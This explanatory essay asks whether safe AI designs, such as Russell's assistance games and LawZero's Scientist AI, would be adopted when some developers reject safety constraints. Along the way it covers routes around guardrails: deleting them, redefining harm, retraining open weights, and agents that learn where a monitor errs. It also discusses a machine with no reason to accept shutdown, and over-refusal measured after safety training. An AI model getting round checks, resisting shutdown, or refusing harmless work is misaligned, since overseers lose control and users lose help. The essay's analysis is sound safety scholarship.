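# Whether safe AI designs get adopted when some developers reject safety constraints

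## The adoption question and the argument behind it

AI safety research is mostly about how to build a powerful AI system that reliably does what people want. If someone finds a way, the next question is whether the companies and governments that build AI would use it, and what would happen if some did not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised this question near the end of *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

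Most of the essay concerns the technical problem. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this is a mistake, because people can rarely write down everything they care about, and a very capable machine will pursue what they wrote. In his alternative, the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a machine has some reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence about their preferences. Russell calls such AI "provably beneficial". He then supposes that researchers have overcome every remaining obstacle to it and asks whether humanity would be safe. He answers "Not necessarily", because people would still have to agree on the design principles, and somebody would have to make sure that no one deployed a system that departed from them.

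He is fairly hopeful about agreement. Researchers would first have to settle on the basic ideas and on templates for building such systems, so that policymakers had something concrete to regulate. After that, he expects economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, because a bad failure damages the whole industry, not just the firm responsible and its victim. His only example is a small one, the standards for phone apps that a computer can check automatically. The reasoning also overlooks that each firm pays for its own precautions, while every firm in the industry benefits from its good name.

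Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement. He writes that the next "Dr. Evil" might remove the safety catch to take over the world, but lose control of his badly designed system and destroy the world by accident. Russell calls this a hugely magnified version of the malware problem, and says the record on malware gives no grounds for optimism.

He offers no figures for that record. Governments and companies have never managed to stop people from writing hostile software, which suggests they would also struggle to stop people from building hostile AI. Yet computer networks have lived with malware for decades, as defenders patch holes and restore backups, at some expense. The record therefore supports Russell's pessimism only if a single bad AI system could do irreparable damage, which he assumes when he writes "hugely magnified." He argues that a machine with the wrong objective could escape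 its owner's control, but in the passage on enforcement he does not consider how such a machine would fare in a world already full of safe ones.

Russell raises the same worry in his other work. In lecture slides, he called provably beneficial AI possible and desirable, but called the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". In the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, he described four lines of research towards AI that is safe by design and conceded that none of them deals with bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems. He added that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible".

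The phone example shows the difference between availability, adoption and compliance. Suppose engineers write a security standard for apps and a program that checks apps against it. The standard is now available. When the company that runs an app store requires the check, and developers write their apps to pass it, they have adopted the standard. Compliance depends on whether the apps actually on the phone meet the standard. A developer can pass the check and add a forbidden function in a later update, and a user can install an app from a website unconnected to the store. Similarly, a safe AI design could be available for years without anyone adopting it, or nearly everyone could adopt it while one laboratory quietly built something else.

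Russell's more recent proposals are mostly about adoption. In a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called for "a barrier across the track", meaning preconditions that a developer must meet before releasing a system. He compared them with the rules for aeroplanes and medicines. Such a barrier works on developers who want to sell their product openly, but does much less to constrain a developer who never asks for permission.

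### How developers build a frontier model

How much a developer that refuses safety constraints could do, and how easily others would notice, depends on what it takes to build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The developer first needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. It then trains a neural network, which Russell describes in his testimony as a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. For a language model, the training program shows the network a vast quantity of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The ChatGPT model Russell discusses had 175 billion parameters and learned from several hundred billion words. The final parameters, also called the weights, are for practical purposes the model, and anyone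 with a copy of them and enough chips can run it.

After this run, a network can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Paid workers write sample conversations for it to imitate. Other workers rank its answers for accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics, and the developer uses the rankings to adjust the parameters again. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse help with, say, making a poison comes from this stage. Part of its skill does too, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in capability increasingly come from such later training. Developers now also train models to reason through a problem before answering.

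The last stage is deployment, when a company may keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, which lets it filter requests and watch for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual practice as defence-in-depth, in which developers put safeguards into training, deployment and later monitoring so that one layer may catch what another misses. A safe-by-design system is instead meant to be safe because of how its developer built and trained it, without filters or rules added afterwards. Candidates include Russell's systems that are uncertain about human preferences and Bengio's Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes Russell saying that adding safety to a finished system "just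 absolutely doesn't work".

The boundary between designing a system to be safe and improving its safety afterward is less sharp than that remark suggests. In his testimony, Russell listed training on human rankings among the methods related to safety by design, but elsewhere he called it a highly porous way of improving safety after the fact.

A company may also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model or retrain it, and retraining can remove the safeguards. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Russell warned that within a year such models could be capable enough that releasing them would amount to handing a weapon to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and then make biological weapons. He said the safeguard has to be in the chips because nobody can stop software from spreading. He had already proposed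 to the Senate that hardware check every program. China has embraced publishing weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and researchers say that this is narrowing the gap in capability with the United States.

Some of these systems are agents, which in current usage means AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, rather than only answering or predicting. Russell's textbook uses the word more broadly, for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. Agents in the current sense affect what a developer that rejects safety constraints could do, because they don't need a person to carry out their plans.

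The computation, or compute, used in a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100, a chip made by Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a thousand of them would need about nine days to complete this run. Frontier runs are now far larger. Because data centres contain many kinds of chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents can do the work of 100,000 H100s.

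At the training stage, hostile AI looks more like a heavy industrial product than like malware. A person can write a virus on a laptop, but a frontier training run needs a large stock of chips. Russell told the Senate that only a very few producers can make these chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars. The malware comparison fits much better once the weights have been published or stolen, because copying a file is nearly free and retraining a model takes a small fraction of the original compute.

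### Five premises

A safe design can go unused for two reasons. Some developers are willing to adopt it but are deterred by the cost or by what their rivals are doing. Others refuse safety constraints regardless of the cost or what anyone else does. Standards and incentives are aimed at willing developers, while Dr. Evil is the extreme case of a refusing one. The argument from "a safe design exists" to "the world is safe" has five premises.

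1. A design exists that is safe when a developer builds it to specification.
2. Willing developers will adopt it.
3. The rest of the world could withstand whatever a refusing developer builds.
4. Monitors would find a hidden project.
5. Governments would stop the projects that they knew of.

The outcome is safe if premises 1 and 2 hold and either premise 3 or both 4 and 5 hold. A refusing developer that works in the open doesn't have to be found, so premise 4 isn't needed in that case. If every developer adopts the design and keeps to it, there is nothing to withstand, find or stop, and premise 1 is enough. Universal adoption is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because the world can tolerate a refusing developer that it can either withstand or find and stop. Safety is also possible without premises 1 and 2. Russell mentions the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*, in which societies ban intelligent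 machines altogether. A ban needs no safe design, though it depends even more on detection and enforcement.

Premise 1 is weaker today than the argument requires. Russell told the Senate that nobody yet had the technical understanding to write a template like those regulators have for nuclear power plants, with reasonably guaranteed safety.

Premise 2 is a substantive claim, though it may sound true by definition, because developers are willing only on certain conditions and the premise claims that those conditions will be met. One condition concerns the safety tax, which is whatever performance, time or money a developer gives up by building the safe version. The other concerns what rivals do. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman's account of a conversation with Russell, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop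 if everyone else agreed to stop too. They were talking about halting, not about adopting a safe design, but their statements illustrate conditional willingness.

People disagree about how many developers are like that. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that too many AI companies genuinely want to race. He rejects the idea that they all wish to slow down but feel forced to compete. Companies that want to race aren't quite refusing developers, because they might still adopt a safe design that had no drawbacks. But their desire to race suggests that an agreement among rivals would free fewer of them to be careful than Gilman's account implies.

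Opinions about Dr. Evil divide over premise 3. If he builds an unconstrained system, one of similar capability without the safe design or with its safeguards removed, the hopeful view is that safe systems would by then be far more numerous and could find and patch security holes before his system used them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that match people across most kinds of thinking) would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what defence would take. If Byrnes is right, the argument depends entirely on premises 4 and 5.

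Those two premises have to hold for every dangerous project. To use invented numbers, if monitors find a hidden project nine times in ten, and governments stop nine in ten of those they find, each project has an 81 per cent chance of being stopped in time. With five independent projects, the chance of stopping them all is about 35 per cent. If there is also an even chance that premise 3 is true, and the world could withstand a project that got through, the chance that the world stops every project or withstands those it misses is about 67 per cent. Real projects would not be independent. An agency that has caught one knows better where to look for the next, but a method of hiding that works once may work for all five.

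## What a safe design guarantees and what it leaves to the builder

Two proposals are detailed enough to test premise 1. One is the Scientist AI, proposed by LawZero, a non-profit research organisation. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he was launching LawZero to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. The other proposal is Russell's.

### An AI without goals

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's March 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to act on that preference. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three,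 and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of them removes much of the danger. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have few affordances and as close to no goals as possible.

Limiting a system's affordances protects less than it seems to, because people act on what a trusted system tells them. A system that only answers questions could still steer events through its answers if it had a reason to. Most of the design therefore aims to prevent the system from having goals, which LawZero thinks current training introduces at two points. Developers first train models to imitate human text, which people write with purposes in mind, and then reward the models for answers that people approve of.

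To keep a model from imitating people, LawZero rewrites its training data, a step called contextualization. An ordinary language model trained on a web page containing the sentence "The Earth is flat" learns to produce such sentences. LawZero instead turns the sentence into a "communication act", a record that a certain source made this claim at a certain time. It reserves a separate factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. When the network explains why someone made a claim, it must also assign a probability to the claim itself. If the internet filled up with flat-Earth pages, the network would learn more about the people who write them without having to conclude that they were right. A user can put a question in the factual form and get the probability that something is true, instead of an imitation of what a person would say about it.

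The remedy for the dangers of reward is consequence invariance, which means that the training process scores the network on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, and never on what happened after somebody used its answers. Bengio explained in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that an AI rewarded for the accuracy of all its future forecasts would have a reason to make the world easier to forecast, and that killing everyone would achieve this. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a reward for the result. It also bars developers from choosing between saved versions of a network by checking how their forecasts turned out after release.

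Some forecasts change the events they predict. If voters trusted an AI enough to elect whichever of two candidates it predicted would win, either prediction would prove correct, and the AI would in effect be choosing the winner. LawZero's approach is to ask how likely the event would be if the system announced a given forecast. This question has one correct answer for each possible announcement. Ordinary code outside the network then searches for an announcement that would remain accurate after people hear it. If there are several, the code chooses among them by criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is an open problem.

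The network described so far, the estimator, only produces probabilities. A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and lines of argument. It doesn't need to be neutral, because it can act only with the estimator's approval. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the generator to a powerful but untrusted prover and the estimator to a limited but trustworthy verifier, an arrangement that computer scientists have studied for decades.

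### The theorem and its assumptions

The formal safety case followed in the summer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analyse the estimator, which they call the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of possible causal models of the world, favouring the simpler ones, and updating on all the data. The training loss measures distance from this posterior and is zero only when the Predictor matches it on every question. Honesty here means reporting these probabilities regardless of the answer's effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data.

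The Predictor also serves as a guardrail on its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if no answer is given. The code compares the two estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale, a tenfold rise in a small risk is an increase of about 2.3, whether the risk started at one in a million or one in a thousand. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

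No real network will match the target exactly, so the worry is that training might produce an imperfect Predictor that is also dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit set by the designer. They sort all possible Predictors into bands of roughly equal loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

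probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares. As a made-up example, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could raise the share a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

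Safety therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 risky messages for each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also argue that C is small because training under consequence invariance gives no signal towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

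The chatbot figure is much less reassuring if errors are not independent, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming independence in their theorem. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might miss it in all 10,000 messages, and the probability of missing them all would then be the probability of that single blind spot. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their appendix, which is that the estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

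Even a perfectly honest Predictor may be unsafe behind the guardrail, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. The data must also contain enough information for the system to recognise the hazard. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but don't provide a finished algorithm, and they admit that strict consequence invariance is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

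Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that a rough first version was still only a plan, and that the mathematics would probably not apply to it because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. The guarantee requires training a network from scratch. LawZero also wants to retrain existing models with the new objective, which is cheaper and might make them more honest, but the theorem would not cover the result. In July, LawZero was still proposing experiments to test its assumptions. There is therefore a serious argument for Premise 1, but so far no frontier system that it could apply to.

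### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's alternative is based on what he calls an assistance game between a person and a machine. The machine's job is to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises those probabilities as it observes the person's choices, requests and commands. The person may behave differently because the machine is watching, for example by demonstrating something slowly to teach it.

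Russell reports that, in this framework, a machine uncertain about a person's preferences has a "nonnegative incentive" to let the person switch it off, which means that by its own estimate it never loses by doing so. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a household robot is about to book its owner a holiday. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot shows her the plan and lets her switch it off, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the highest of the three options. The gain of 4 over booking without asking comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by letting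 her switch it off.

The example assumes that the owner always knows what is good for her. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, leaving the decision to her is worth 6 − 10e. Once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, this falls below 2, and the robot would do better to go ahead without her. The result therefore holds only if the person is sufficiently rational or the machine correctly allows for her mistakes. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed perfect play would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Russell counts allowing for human mistakes among the open problems.

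Russell lists other difficulties. People's preferences change, and a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Researchers would also have to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other branches of AI without the assumption of a known objective. Researchers have proved results about idealised games within Russell's framework, but he does not give a procedure for training a frontier model with the same properties.

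### A builder who does not want the guarantee

Even if researchers solve all these problems, both guarantees would still be conditional. LawZero's would apply only to Predictors produced by a certain kind of training, and Russell's only to machines with a certain kind of uncertainty. A guarantee about the world would have to cover every powerful system that anybody runs, including those whose builders have no interest in either proposal. A better proof about the design cannot provide that guarantee, because the proof assumes that the builder followed the specification.

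The simplest way for a developer to get the Scientist AI's intelligence without its restraint is to leave out the guardrail, or to set its threshold so high that it never withholds anything. The developer could also keep the guardrail but change what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues let the designer choose the harmful event, so a would-be dictator could define harm as harm to himself. They also set aside the possibility that someone might engineer the training data or the starting assumptions so that even honest predictions led towards a harmful outcome.

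Adding a goal is not much harder. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and carry out the most likely one. The Predictor would remain honest, but the combination would be an agent. LawZero itself intends to build agents on the Predictor, because there is demand for them, and to train them so that a safety goal constrains the user's goal. Another developer could build the same kind of agent without the safety goal. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail" or tell the system to fend for itself.

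In an assistance game, the equivalent step is to fix the objective. Russell points out that the standard model of AI, with its fixed objective, is an extreme special case of his own model. In the holiday example, a developer would only have to change the robot's 60 per cent to 100 per cent to remove its reason for accepting the off switch.

A hostile builder may not even have to alter the design. A machine that plays an assistance game only with that builder learns what he wants and helps him get it. It lets him switch it off, but has no such reason to defer to his victims. Russell also lists how to weigh the preferences of many people, including evil ones, as an open problem, and any solution would bind only the developers who adopted it.

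Neither guarantee protects the world from a builder who rejects it. LawZero acknowledges this in its announcement, which excludes deliberate human misuse from the safety case. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that technical safety is not enough and that countries need to agree on how to manage the risks of AI and the power it confers. He now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control. Russell proposes that chips should run only programs with a checked safety proof. This would take the decision away from the builder, but it depends on hardware that can tell a safe design from an unsafe one.

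### Whether publishing the design helps the wrong people

A developer who rejects safety constraints might still benefit from safe-design research. Bengio argues that the Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because its training forces it to reason in explicit steps that the network can evaluate separately. If he is right, a developer could use the reasoning method without the guardrail. Research on inferring what people want would also help someone who wanted to manipulate them.

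How much this matters depends on what LawZero releases. The published papers contain definitions, requirements and proofs. Anyone who used them to build a dangerous system would still need a contextualization algorithm, a great deal of engineering and enough chips for a large training run. Such a developer could more easily build a capable agent with the methods LawZero wants to replace, which work well and are widely known. A trained Predictor would help such a developer more, because most of the expensive work would already be done. If its weights were open, its safeguards would be as easy to remove as any other model's. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed out that a bad actor can simply delete the code that contains the safety conditions.

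LawZero proposes to limit access to the Scientist AI (SAI), which Fornasiere and colleagues write "will need to be restricted and regulated". They think a safe public version is feasible and may need only two restrictions. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they could not ask how agents would behave. The second restriction is meant to stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the Scientist AI would screen out these questions and any others likely to lead to significant harm. These safeguards work only while the operator keeps the weights on its own machines, because anyone who stole a copy could ask it anything.

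### Guardrails on other people's agents

The Scientist AI could make other AI systems safer without replacing them. A company could keep its existing agent and use the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm from each action the agent proposed. The company's software would block the action if the estimate was too high. LawZero presents this as an early use of its work. Bengio expects that such a guardrail would need less computing power than a full agent of the same standard because it specialises in predicting harm. He also expects that even an imperfect guardrail would give developers more time to build something better.

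He also argues that it would improve on the monitors companies use now. A small monitoring model may be too weak to understand what a clever agent is doing. A large one is usually an agent itself, trained in a similar way and possibly with the same faults, so a company that distrusts its agent has little reason to trust the monitor. A Predictor trained differently would at least be an independent check.

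If the reply is right, even willing developers do not all need to adopt the safe design. They could keep building the agents that customers pay for, as long as they ran them behind a trustworthy guardrail. This asks much less of a company than abandoning its products.

The agent's operator has to install the guardrail. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* makes this point about AI companies in general, which LawZero would have to persuade. Persuasion may work on a company that fears an embarrassing accident, but it will not work on someone who built the agent to do what the guardrail would block. A bank could use the Predictor to screen messages from strangers' agents, but it would then be defending itself against a system it doesn't control. Premise 3 covers whether such defences would be enough.

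Installing a guardrail may not be enough either. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the "completely adversarial case is hopeless", because every guardrail makes mistakes and an agent trained to get past it can learn to find them. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as a single network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. This would protect better than adding a guardrail to a finished agent, but the developer would have to cooperate from the start of training.

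## What safety costs the developer who adopts it

Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the safety tax as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent one that is not. Both are systems that the same developer could build, so a safe system could outperform every rival's product and still carry a tax.

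In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. He measured lost performance by the computing power needed to make up for it. Suppose the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned model's single attempt. It then needs twice the computation, a tax of 100 per cent. A company can use this measure to convert a drop in a test score into an amount of money and compare it with its prices.

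Development costs include researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three. He warned that this saving might not last, because the same methods would stop working once models did tasks too hard for people to judge. The main drawback of designs like Russell's may be delay. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates training an AI to have human values as fairly cheap and very good for performance, but probably slow to get working.

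A fourth cost is losing some uses of the model. Leike counts this as part of performance, but it is treated separately here because ordinary tests miss it. For example, refusing to draw a politician doesn't lower a model's score in mathematics. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and those two spread more widely, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too.

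He thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch supplier. According to the discussion site EA Forum, Christiano sees two ways to deal with such a tax. One is to persuade developers to accept it or help them agree to accept it together. The other is for researchers to try to reduce it.

### Safety that customers do not pay for

Some safety work pays for itself, because customers want a product that works. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, therefore suggests thinking of safety as what remains after excluding everything that also makes the product more competitive. He means the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of the customer.

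Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells an agent that runs laboratory equipment. Making it more reliable costs 4 per customer, and customers will pay 7 more for it because it ruins fewer experiments. Making it check whether an experiment could produce something dangerous costs another 5, partly in sales lost when it refuses harmless work. The check prevents harm worth 30 to people outside the laboratory, but customers pay nothing extra for it. The company would make 3 by improving reliability alone and lose 2 by doing both, so the tax on protecting outsiders is 5. The company therefore has a reason to leave out the check, even though it prevents harm worth six times its cost. Measuring the safety programme as a whole would understate this tax, because the two improvements together cost 9 and bring in 7, a difference of only 2.

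Jensen and colleagues represent the size of the tax with a single parameter, θ. In their model, a developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, X<sub>p</sub>, and safety, X<sub>s</sub>. Its performance is p = B·X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, and its safety is

s = A · X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · p<sup>−θ</sup>,

where s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B are the productivity of each kind of spending, and α and β determine how fast its returns diminish. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, a developer that quadruples its spending on performance must spend eight times as much on safety to keep the same odds. At θ = 0.5, it need only double its safety spending.

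If θ is zero or negative, there is no trade-off. Jensen and colleagues think this could happen in markets where customers only want safe systems, such as the market for self-driving cars. That is a favourable case, because the buyer rides in the car. They note that even there, letting a car drive itself on city streets as well as highways would make it more useful but harder to keep safe. They do not estimate θ for AI, and acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

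### What safety training costs

The best measurements are of safety training applied to a finished model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They define the safety tax as T = max(J₀ − J₁, 0), where J₀ and J₁ are the model's performance on ordinary reasoning tasks before and after safety training.

One of Sun and colleagues' models, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 73.35 across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Training it with STAR-1, an existing method that uses examples of safe reasoning, reduced the average to 68.70, and Alpha-align, another existing method, reduced it to 64.36. The model averaged 73.84 after training with their own method. At each training step, they calculate which change to the parameters would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning.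 If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would worsen reasoning. The rest still improves safety and, to a first approximation, does not harm reasoning.

The 0.49 rise in the overall average is too small to show that the method improved the model's performance. One of the five tests is a mathematics contest with 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds 0.67 to the average. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

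Safety training can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones. It refused 4.67 per cent of them before safety training and 47.67 per cent afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.33 per cent. T excludes these refusals because it covers only reasoning tasks. In return, the model's average on two safety tests rose from 51.68 to 96.05. The requests were deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals.

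Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which greater safety came with a greater loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model and should not be assumed in advance. The results from *SAVeR²* support the second view, since the best and worst methods applied to the same model differed by more than nine points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences: examples written by people or other models may fit poorly with the way the model already reasons.

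Refusals also depend on how a model is trained. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares models' answers to questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of benign ones. Among 17 models of known size, the gap between these rates had no clear relation to size, but within two model families it widened with each further stage of training.

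Developers can also address safety earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method needs no new algorithm or architecture, so a developer could fit it into an existing training run. It is closer to safety by design than later training is, but it doesn't provide a guarantee like the one LawZero is seeking.

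The clearest example of a negative tax is an old one, InstructGPT. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model had been trained to try to help, which customers pay for. As he points out, the comparison leaves out restrictions on content, which are closer to the neglected remainder Dafoe describes.

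### What filters cost

Anthropic has more directly measured the burden of protecting outsiders. Its constitutional classifiers are separate programs that screen conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these increases limited its practical use.

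Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a replacement for the company's earlier classifiers. A classifier that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. The paper puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single trick that would extract detailed answers to all eight test questions.

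By Leike's standard, the first version was too expensive for a competitive market and the second is easily affordable. Engineers cut the cost by a factor of more than 20 in about a year, so an early estimate of a safety tax can be far too high. But these are the company's own figures, and the 1 per cent excludes the cost of developing and testing the classifiers. The classifiers also cover only a narrow range of misuse, and recognising every way an agent might do harm would be much harder.

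### The cost of giving up agency

The Scientist AI answers questions and has no goals of its own, much like what Holden Karnofsky called a tool AI in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a person, who can use it or ignore it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky thought a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. The independent researcher Gwern disagrees. He argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because agents act faster and learn better.

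Gwern bases his case for speed on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time taken by a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. He writes that in chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

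The coding agents in use in 2026 can edit a program, run the tests, read the errors and try again many times before a programmer looks at the result. A tool that only suggested edits would need her at every step. If review used to take a fifth of the time and she still reviews the finished work, the whole job can become at most five times faster, which gives her a reason to review less. But software suits agents unusually well, because tests are quick and most mistakes are easy to undo. An AI that designs drugs has to wait for clinical trials whether or not a person approves each step, so acting without approval would save much less time.

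On learning, Gwern argues that a system does better when it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how much computation to spend on a problem. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when acting does not help. He also counts attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input, as a useful action. But a model can do that without preferring one state of the world to another, and models that only answer questions do it all the time.

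His point is stronger for reinforcement learning. Developers use it to train models to reason, and LawZero's rules exclude its ordinary form, so a developer that adopted the Scientist AI would give up a productive training method. Bengio hopes that explicit reasoning steps would more than make up for the loss, but nobody will know whether the design lowers or raises performance overall until LawZero trains a large version.

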